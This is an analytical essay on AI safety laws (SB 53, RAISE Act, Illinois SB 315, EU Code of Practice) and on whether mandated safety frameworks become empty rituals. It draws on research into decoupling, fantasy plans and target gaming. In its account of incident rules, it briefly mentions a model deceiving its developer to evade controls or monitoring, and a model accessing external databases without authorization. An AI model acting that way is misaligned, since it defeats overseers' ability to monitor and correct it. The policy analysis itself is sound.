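# Will legally required AI safety frameworks become compliance rituals?

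## What the new AI laws require developers to write

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed laws for companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. These laws work mainly through documents. A developer must write down how it assesses and limits the risk that a model causes a catastrophe, publish that document or give it to a regulator, and report on each new model it releases. The American laws let the company decide most of the substance, including how strict its tests are and how much protection is enough.

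Governments have required documents of this kind before, from their own agencies and from private firms. A required plan is a planning or risk document that a law obliges an organization to write, whether or not the organization then uses it. Many such plans became rituals, meaning that staff produced them on schedule and in the correct form but no decision changed because of them. Some stayed in use. Whether AI developers' safety frameworks become rituals too matters because the American statutes contain little else that would hold back a dangerous model. If a framework is a ritual, it reassures the public without changing what the company does.

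### Where the frameworks came from

Companies published AI safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each named dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, and tied stronger safeguards to them. At a summit in Seoul, also in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised to publish such documents. Legislators cited uneven practice as their reason for making frameworks mandatory. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) credit the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice, but add that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Legislators also did not know what else to require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie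 Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, explains that a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave society exposed. Legislators responded to this dilemma by requiring disclosure, which lets companies design the safeguards while the state collects evidence for later rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

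### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The framework requirement applies only to large frontier developers.

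The law concerns a narrow class of very large harms. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires that the model do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that harms one user.

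The statute defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A large developer must publish one on its website and describe in it how it approaches ten matters:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
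3. applying safeguards in line with the results;
4. reviewing assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. revising the framework, with any criteria that trigger a revision;
7. securing unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
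9. running internal governance that ensures all of this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they approach each item, but it sets no capability threshold, test or safeguard of its own. Read literally, the law could allow a company to satisfy the fifth item by explaining when it brings in outside evaluators, even if it seldom does so.

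A large developer must "implement" and "comply with" the framework it writes, so a promise that was voluntary in 2024 becomes legally enforceable once it is included. A vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, and an attorney general would struggle to prove a breach, so a company's lawyers have some reason to prefer loose wording. The company must review the framework at least once a year and can change it. After a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. No official has to approve the change, and the statute sets no standard for the justification.

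The second document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must provide only basic information: a website, contact details, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework, but it doesn't have to publish the assessments themselves. It may put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers were already publishing with new models.

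A model can also do damage before any customer uses it. A large developer must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and announces in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law.

Incident reports go to the same office. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only four kinds of event count. Three involve harm: theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control over a model that results in the same, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a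 model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another organization's database and injured nobody would probably not count unless it had also deceived its own developer in this way. Ziosi lists unauthorized access to external databases among the documented incidents of the past year, and urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

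SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable at the time are exempt. Developers may redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require them to send the full text to anyone.

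The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the same chapter but face no fine for violating them.

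California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and, from January 2027, must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized annual summary of them. It cannot reject a developer's framework, and the statute lets it issue regulations only to recognize federal incident-reporting rules as equivalent to California's. In a comparison of the state laws, the law firm Akerman noted that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer complies with its own framework.

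SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints and share them with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The act sets no fixed schedule for giving leadership any other safety information, such as the framework or the risk assessments.

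### New York and Illinois

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York eventually used it as one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amendment replaced the first text with one that follows California's closely, often word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that third-party audits, whistleblower protections and higher fines were dropped from earlier drafts.

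The final text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same two thresholds and ten items, but the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Whether that produces fuller documents probably depends on a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. Unlike its California counterpart, this office can make rules to implement the whole law, and the act mentions that it might consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The office must also agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California the developer decides alone. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having reasonable grounds to believe, that it has occurred. Penalties are up to $1 million for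 a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contact persons, renew it every two years, and share the cost of running the office.

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York had dropped such a requirement. Under the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the framework and reporting duties. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted material and must assess internal controls, including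 whether the company has designated senior people to implement the framework and given them real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The rest of the Illinois act is mostly California's text, including the whistleblower protections and the use of "approaches" without "in detail". Its incident-reporting deadline and scale of penalties match New York's. The act also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable.

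Illinois's disclosure statement and whistleblower duties start on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The subsections on transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports have no start date of their own, so as the statute is written, they take effect with the act in 2027. For that first year, a large developer must summarize in Illinois the assessments it made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though California already does. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* traces the 2028 date to a late set of amendments in May 2026, which drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

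### The European Union

Under the European rules, by contrast, developers write mainly for the regulator. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The act presumes that this class begins at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American figure, and sets no revenue threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to a summary by Georgetown University's CSET.

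Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that the code is an adequate way to show compliance and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that they do.

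The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires much more than a description of approaches. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one its model has not yet reached, and justify why its criteria keep risk acceptable. It must also estimate when it expects to have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. Unlike the three states' laws, the Code lets a signatory proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess again, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. The company still writes the criteria and judges the risks itself, but it must use that judgment to decide whether to proceed.

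The company sends its unredacted framework to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, within five business days of approving it internally. By the time a model goes on the market, the company also sends a Model Report, roughly the European counterpart of the transparency report but much more detailed. A company acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail, and how the company decided to go ahead. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples and for detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every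 six months, with some exceptions.

The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. By contrast, the American laws let anyone read the published framework but don't guarantee that any official will see the unredacted version.

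The Code also goes further on internal governance. At least every twelve months after a model goes on the market, a signatory must assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it, recording any lapses and the reasons for them. It must also assign responsibility for risk at every level. One way to do this is to have a board committee for oversight and an executive who monitors risk without also running research or product development. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category covers cyberattacks and stolen model weights whether or not anyone was hurt, so the database break-in that would probably escape SB 53 could well be reportable under the Code.

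The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

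### The four regimes compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 |
| Who must have a framework | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Code signatories with systemic-risk models (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) |
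| Content | How the developer "approaches" ten items | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As California | Risk tiers, acceptance criteria, forecasts, assigned responsibility |
| Who gets the unredacted framework | Nobody, by statute | Nobody, unless the new office makes a rule | The auditor | The AI Office |
| Rule against release at unacceptable risk | None | None | None | Yes, by the company's own criteria |
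| Independent audit of compliance | None | None | Every year | Outside assurance "as appropriate" |
| First incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The three state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and elsewhere. A company can largely write one document for all three states and the EU. METR (2025), a group that evaluates frontier models, drafted an example framework that marks which passages derive from the EU Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. A shared template saves work and makes frameworks easier to compare.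 It also lets a company that wants only to comply copy sentences that would apply equally well to any of its competitors.

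## What it means for a required plan to become a ritual

A required plan has become a ritual when it changes no decision. Three related faults are easy to confuse with this. Boilerplate is text so general that it could appear unchanged in another organization's plan or in last year's. Gaming means choosing goals, measures or wording that meet the requirement without producing the result lawmakers wanted. Decoupling is a gap between the document outsiders see and how the organization works.

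A reader can detect boilerplate from the text alone. Detecting gaming requires comparing the chosen measure with its purpose, and detecting decoupling requires looking inside the organization. None of these checks is enough to establish whether a plan is a ritual, because that depends on how the plan affects decisions. A company might accurately describe in detail what it already does and would have done anyway. Its plan would be a ritual even though it contained no boilerplate, gaming or decoupling. Gaming, however, can change many decisions, some for the worse, so a gamed plan is not necessarily a ritual.

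### How the document separates from the work

The standard account of decoupling comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Most theorists assumed that organizations adopt formal structure (the offices, goals, policies and procedures they have on paper) to coordinate their work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations also adopt it because laws, professions and public opinion treat it as a mark of a properly run organization. This brings legitimacy, which in turn brings money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the work improves.

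The rules that bring legitimacy are general, while the work varies from case to case, so following them to the letter often interferes with the work. Rules from different sources also conflict. An organization would lose support if it refused the rules and discredit itself if it openly admitted they didn't fit. Close inspection would only document the mismatch. Managers therefore keep the formal structure but let the work depart from it. They delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely, avoid data on results and turn inspection into a formality. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients", so a hospital can count treatments without revealing how many worked.

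Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments tend to accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because that is more stable than checking. In Meyer and Rowan's account, this doesn't require anyone to lie. They expected the result to be an industry whose members look alike on paper but differ widely in practice.

They expected less of this where customers can judge the product for themselves, and more in schools, research units and government bureaucracies, whose output is hard to judge. Protection against a catastrophe that has never happened must be among the hardest outputs to judge, which is a reason to take the theory seriously for AI frameworks.

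Auditing, the obvious remedy, can also become a ritual. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, by the accounting scholar Michael Power, traces the spread of auditing since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Politicians demand accountability, auditors need something they can check, and organizations create measures and records to make themselves "auditable". The records then begin to stand in for the work. Value-for-money audits, for example, were supposed to focus on whether policies were effective but in practice tended to examine measurable outputs and cost, according to a summary of Power's research published by REF, the British national assessment of university research.

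Illinois will face this problem when its annual audits begin. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran a test on the stated date far more easily than they can judge whether the test was any good. But Power later modelled how audit trails shape organizations and concluded that auditing does not inherently subvert what an organization values and may even add to it (*Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, 2019).

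### Plans for what nobody can control

Meyer and Rowan explain why an organization might ignore a workable plan. The sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans that, he argued, had no chance of working. In *Mission Improbable*, he called plans for nuclear war, reactor meltdowns and giant oil spills "fantasy documents" that served organizations and the public as symbols of control.

Such a plan begins when an organization faces a danger it does not know how to handle and an audience that wants reassurance. Planners then borrow from a smaller problem they understand. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) gives the example of electrical utilities, which based their plans for nuclear accidents on their successful plans for natural disasters. Planners also use technical language to make an unknown danger look like an acceptable risk. Guillén stresses that fantasy documents emerge from conflict among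 companies, regulators, courts, consultants and protest groups, not from managers alone. The US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war specified who would replace whom in the chain of command, but members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters.

Clarke's best-documented case is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, which represented the pipeline's seven owners, had a 248-page contingency plan. State regulators had insisted that it include a scenario for an 8.4-million-gallon spill. Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* reports that this scenario took up two pages. In it, Alyeska assumed low seas, good visibility, flawless communications and winds of five knots, compared with eight knots for a spill one-fiftieth the size. It expected only 5 percent of the oil to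 remain in the environment.

On the day of the accident the responders had 4,000 of the nearly 500,000 gallons of chemical dispersant they needed. The barge that should have carried floating barriers to the ship had been unloaded, and reloading it took ten hours. By the third day the wind was blowing at 70 miles per hour. In the University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke later explained that the planners had taken assumptions from small spills in fairly closed waters, where a cleanup can succeed, and applied them almost unchanged to a large spill.

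The state's environmental agency had approved the plan. I think an approval like that matters more than the bad forecast because it stops people from questioning the plan.

### Vague laws and copied wording

Boilerplate comes instead from laws that leave their central terms open. Lauren Edelman, a scholar of organizations and law, studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Her 1992 article, summarized in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), identified three features that leave organizations to work out compliance for themselves: the law is ambiguous, it regulates procedures, and its enforcement is weak.

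Employers responded by setting up visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. When one of these survived a legal challenge, or never faced one, other employers copied it. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) examines how courts treated these procedures. Judges could come to accept a grievance procedure as evidence that an employer had made a reasonable effort, whether or not the procedure reduced discrimination, though some judges refused to. Where judges accepted it, a structure that employers had invented became part of what the law meant. This is symbolic compliance, in which an organization satisfies the authorities by displaying a structure that signals obedience.

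Wording can spread in the same way. Once a regulator has accepted a sentence, a lawyer at the next company has good reason to reuse it rather than improve it. *Let's Talk* (2019), a review essay on Edelman's later book, finds her analysis "remarkably relevant" to financial regulation, where the law is also ambiguous, there are no clear measures of outcomes, and lawyers interpret the rules for firms. SB 53 fits this description fairly well. It requires developers to describe their approach to industry best practice, and the industry largely decides what that practice is.

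### How organizations game a target

A precise requirement prevents vague wording but encourages gaming. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the English health service in the early 2000s, when the government published ratings of hospitals and ambulance services and managers could lose their jobs over missed targets. It describes three forms of gaming familiar from Soviet factories. If planners base next year's target on this year's output, managers have a reason to hold output down. If there is a single threshold, managers who already exceed it have a reason to let performance slip toward it. Managers can also neglect whatever isn't measured.

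Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some managed only 40 percent; afterwards, even the worst came close to 70. But investigators found that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times, and the records showed a spike in arrivals at eight minutes instead of the expected smooth decline. The share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening also ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

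Bevan and Hood point out that a met target is consistent, from the outside, with four situations. All may be well, or the organization may have met the target by neglecting what nobody measures, satisfied the target's terms while acting against its purpose, or manipulated the data.

Gaming does not prove that a requirement failed. In March 2003 almost no patients in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, which had no such ratings. LSE, where Bevan worked, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the English targets reduced waiting times. Bevan and Hood were more cautious because nobody had systematically audited the figures.

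The government set the targets that English hospitals had to meet, but a frontier developer chooses its own, so it can game them from the start by picking a threshold it does not expect to reach. It also has a reason to keep its strictest practices out of the framework, because SB 53 makes the framework's contents binding.

### One clause written four ways

Suppose that an invented developer, Corvid, must state when it will delay a release. It has a test in which people with no training in biology attempt a set of difficult tasks with a model's help. A substantive commitment might read:

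> If novices using the model complete more than 20 percent of the tasks, we will not release it until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards and has failed. The head of safety testing judges the result. Only the board may overrule that judgment, and it must publish its reasons within 30 days.

An outsider can say what would break this promise and who would have broken it. The boilerplate version offers neither:

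> We are committed to responsible development. Before release we conduct appropriate evaluations consistent with industry best practice, and we may delay release where results indicate a need for further mitigation.

Any competitor could publish those sentences tomorrow. Corvid could release any model at all without contradicting them.

For the gamed version, Corvid keeps the outside team, the head of safety testing and the board, and changes only the opening condition:

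> If novices using the model complete more than 50 percent of the tasks, on a single attempt and without internet access, we will not release it until...

Corvid's staff tested the next model before choosing these terms. Novices using it completed 35 percent of the tasks with one attempt and no internet, and 55 percent with several attempts and a search engine, which is how customers would use the model. The clause looks as rigorous as the substantive one, but it will not delay the release.

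The decoupled version repeats the substantive clause word for word. The difference lies inside the company. A product committee sets the launch date, the head of safety testing receives the results after the announcement, and the outside team starts work a week after customers do. (Companies can also decouple by keeping one document for the law and another for their own staff.)

Each version is hard to enforce against for a different reason. The boilerplate gives California's Attorney General almost nothing to enforce. Corvid complies fully with the gamed clause, and an Illinois auditor could honestly report that it does. The decoupled promise clearly violates SB 53, but the state has no routine way to discover the violation, so it would probably come to light only if an employee complained.

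### Hard cases

Standard wording isn't boilerplate if it is specific. A pilot's checklist is the same for every crew and hardly changes from year to year, but each line names an action to take at a particular moment, and a colleague can see whether the pilot took it. Pilots also train in simulators, which Clarke counts as active contingency planning and contrasts with the thin scenarios in Alaska. Two developers that use the same sentence about testing may therefore both be doing good work, provided that the sentence names an action for somebody to take.

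A plan that nobody reads can still have legal force. Alyeska accepted responsibility in its plan for the immediate response to a spill in Prince William Sound, and that commitment held however unrealistic the plan's scenarios were. An unread plan is more than a ritual if fear of a lawsuit leads the company to buy equipment or postpone a launch, but not if the fear only leads lawyers to soften the wording. A plan can also protect the company from liability, as Edelman found, when a court accepts it as proof of reasonable effort.

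Some plans change a company while people are writing them. A team drafting Corvid's clause might discover that nobody in the company has the authority to stop a launch, and persuade the board to give it to someone. Even if nobody opens the framework again, it was not a ritual that year, because writing it led to that change. It becomes one the following year if staff only update the dates and republish it. A company that hands the drafting to outside counsel, or fills in a template, loses most of the benefit of writing the plan.

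A rule that has never applied is harder to judge. If every model scores 5 percent on Corvid's test, the 20 percent threshold delays none of them, so the record alone cannot show whether the company would obey it. A drill could show this, and so could evidence that engineers changed a model during training to keep it below the threshold.

### Plans that decay and plans that start empty

A required plan may be a ritual from the start, or it may decay into one when people stop using it. The Los Angeles Times' *Set Aside That Optimism If We Want to Avoid Disaster* describes one cause of decay as a "law of increasing optimism". The longer an organization goes without a failure, the less likely its members think one is, and pressure to save money then leads them to neglect the plan. Competition can be another cause. Bevan and Hood compare gaming to Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives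 out good. Honest organizations find themselves at a disadvantage when others game the same targets, and some begin gaming them too. An AI developer would face the same disadvantage if it delayed a model under a strict threshold while a rival released one under a lax threshold.

The oil spill in Alaska involved both kinds of failure. The Coast Guard had cut back its ability to monitor ships near Valdez over the years, which is decay. People disagreed about the plan itself. Some of those involved thought the strategy was sound but carried out too slowly, since the water stayed calm for two days and barriers might have contained the oil. Clarke thought the plan had been hopeless from the beginning, because the slick was too large for any existing equipment. The shortage of dispersant supports his view, since responders had only 4,000 of the 500,000 gallons they needed, and moving faster would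 not have supplied the rest.

To prove that a plan decayed, one must show that it changed a decision early on and later failed to change decisions of the same kind. To prove that a plan was empty from the start, one can compare its promises with the staff, money and knowledge its authors had when they wrote it. Federal agencies' strategic plans have had three decades to decay, but frameworks under SB 53 have been mandatory for only eleven months. A worthless framework today is therefore more likely to have started that way than to have decayed, unless the company had been using a voluntary version since 2023 or 2024.

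The remedies also differ. A decayed plan needs a use routine, a recurring occasion such as a quarterly review at which decision-makers must discuss the information and act on it. If the plan were only rewritten, people would ignore the new version too. An empty plan needs rewriting, perhaps with an admission that nobody yet knows how to control the danger. Quarterly meetings about Alyeska's assumption of five-knot winds would have accomplished very little unless someone had been free to challenge it.

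### Is ceremony harmless?

Meyer and Rowan called the confidence that ceremony generates "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit themselves to an organization's official account also work behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations are less effective overall, and thought that binding people to act in good faith might even serve society better in the long run. On this view, a developer that publishes a hollow framework may come to follow it, as staff learn its vocabulary, new employees take its promises seriously, and dissenters quote it against management.

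Some of that probably happens, but good faith works best where people learn quickly of their mistakes, as when a bus fails to arrive and passengers complain. Bevan and Hood describe a case where good faith was not enough. In the 1990s, the Bristol Royal Infirmary had very high death rates in children's heart surgery. The hospital did not try to conceal the evidence, and the official inquiry found that the people involved were not bad or uncaring. Feedback on catastrophic risk is even weaker, because a company can neglect the risk for years and see nothing go wrong.

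Ceremony also affects people outside the organization, who, by Meyer and Rowan's own account, stop inspecting. Guillén notes that Clarke wavers on whether fantasy documents have no effect or make matters worse by lowering vigilance and discouraging learning. Guillén suspects they make matters worse, and the approval of Alyeska's plan suggests the same. An empty framework is harmless only if regulators, customers and employees would have behaved the same way without it, but much of its purpose is to reassure them.

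The claim that ceremony builds norms can at least be tested over time. If ceremony does build norms, successive frameworks should become more specific, and employees should begin to cite them in disputes about releases. Frameworks that grow longer and vaguer would count against the claim.

### Signs that a reader can check

No single sign identifies a ritual, and each of the following can mislead.

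| Sign | What to compare | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The framework with competitors' and with last year's | Good instructions may be standard, like a checklist |
| Specific numbers | Each threshold with the harm it should prevent | Alyeska predicted recovery rates to the percentage point |
| Named owners | The person responsible with the person who sets the launch date | The owner may have a title and no authority |
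| Convenient thresholds | The date of a change with the date of the test result | New evidence can justify a change |
| Resources | Staff, time and equipment with what the plan requires | Outsiders seldom see budgets |
| Independent results | The company's figures with an outsider's | The two may measure different things |

Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96 percent of patients in English emergency departments spent less than four hours there, but in an independent survey only 77 percent of patients said they had.

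The best evidence that a plan is more than a ritual is a decision that would have gone differently without it, such as a postponed release, an added safeguard, or a canceled project. A company may credit its framework with a delay that had other causes, so the order of events matters. The company should have set the threshold before it had the test result, and had the result before it made the decision. The evidence is stronger if the company gave something up and if people argued against the decision at the time. A release that went ahead can also count as evidence if the record shows that a different result would have stopped it and that the person who received the result had the power to stop it.

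## Strategic plans of US federal agencies since 1993

Federal agencies have had to write strategic plans, annual plans and performance reports since the 1990s. Auditors have surveyed the agencies' managers since 1997, repeating many of the same questions. In *Measuring and Encouraging Performance Information Use in Government*, the public administration scholar Donald Moynihan calls this arguably the most sustained effort anywhere to measure whether officials use such information. Congress and the White House changed the reporting rules several times over the same period, so it is possible to compare what managers did when the law only required agencies to report with what they did once it also required agency leaders to meet to discuss the results.

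### What Congress required in 1993

Congress passed the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA) because it worried that agencies paid more attention to their activities and procedures than to what those achieved. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had found in 1992 that many agencies collected data on single programs but few had information on results that could guide the agency as a whole. According to GAO's *Results-Oriented Government* (2004), a review of the act's first ten years, each agency had to produce three documents:

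- A strategic plan, first due in 1997 and updated at least every three years. It had six required elements: a mission statement, long-term goals, the strategies and resources for reaching them, the link between long-term and annual goals, outside factors that could prevent success, and an account of how program evaluations had shaped the goals, with a schedule of future evaluations.
- An annual performance plan, starting with fiscal year 1999, with goals for the coming year and the indicators the agency would use to measure them.
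- An annual performance report, starting in 2000, comparing results with goals. If the agency missed a goal, it had to explain why and say what it would do about it.

Like SB 53 three decades later, the act listed the topics a document had to address and let its author decide most of the content. Congress expected managers to use the new information to run programs and lawmakers to consult it when they set budgets. It also hoped the public would trust the government more. But the act mostly created reporting routines, or recurring duties to produce and submit information. Agencies had to consult Congress on their strategic plans and send their documents to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, but the act did not require anyone inside an agency to hold regular meetings about them.

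### Better documents

GAO reviewed 27 agencies' draft strategic plans in the summer of 1997. *Managing For Results* (GAO, 1998) reports that all but six lacked at least one required element, and about a third lacked two or more. The final versions that September contained at least some discussion of every element, and GAO judged them a workable foundation. Agencies had filled the formal gaps within a few months, but they made slower progress on the harder work of choosing a direction, coordinating with other agencies and collecting sound data on performance and costs.

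In 2003 GAO compared six agencies' latest documents with their first. The Small Business Administration, for example, had shifted its long-term goals from improving its own processes toward outcomes. GAO also graded the annual plans on how clearly they described intended performance, how specific they were about strategies and resources, and how far a reader could trust the data. Between the 1999 and 2004 plans, five of the six agencies improved on all three measures, while the Department of Energy improved on none. Only the Department of Transportation earned the top grade in every category.

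This progress did not show that planning had changed anything. None of the six strategic plans discussed alternatives the agency had considered, so GAO could not tell whether the agencies had really planned or had produced "simply a recasting of existing activities". Even a well-written plan would be a ritual if it only restated what the agency was already doing.

### More measures, but little more use

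To look for the effect on decisions, GAO surveyed random samples of federal managers about what performance measures they had and what they did with the information. Except in the first row, the figures below count only managers who answered "to a great extent" or "to a very great extent".

| Share of federal managers who said that... | 1997 | 2003 | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
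| their programs had performance measures | 76% | 89% | Yes |
| they had measures of outcomes | 32% | 55% | Yes |
| they used performance information to allocate resources | 62% | 60% | No |
| they used it to adopt new approaches or change work processes | 66% | 56% | Yes, a fall |
| funding decisions for their programs rested on results | 20% | 25% | No |
| their superiors changed programs on the basis of results | 16% | 23% | Yes |

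After six years, managers had more and better measures, many more than before, but used them about as much as they had at the start. Across nine management activities, the share reporting heavy use in 2003 ranged from 41 to 60 percent. Managers did see their superiors act on results somewhat more often (last row), but fewer than a quarter saw this happen to a great extent.

Answers to two other questions suggest that many managers worked toward goals without using their agency's GPRA plan. Before the questionnaire mentioned GPRA, GAO asked managers to what extent they considered their agency's strategic goals when they set program activities, allocated resources or thought about changes. Between 66 and 79 percent said to a great or very great extent. When GAO then asked about the annual goals in the agency's GPRA plan, the figures fell to between 22 and 27 percent. Some managers may have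 overstated their use of strategic goals in answering the first question, but many in GAO's focus groups also said they set goals and measured results in their daily work without connecting any of it to the documents the law required. This is a mild form of decoupling, since the work itself may have been sound.

One reason may be that most managers had no part in writing the plans. Only 14 percent thought their agency gave much consideration to their contributions or comments, including 43 percent of senior executives and 12 percent of other managers. Ten years after GPRA passed, a fifth of managers said they knew nothing about it. When GAO asked whether it had improved their agency's ability to deliver results to the public, 23 percent agreed at least moderately, and 38 percent said they had no basis to judge or that the question did not apply.

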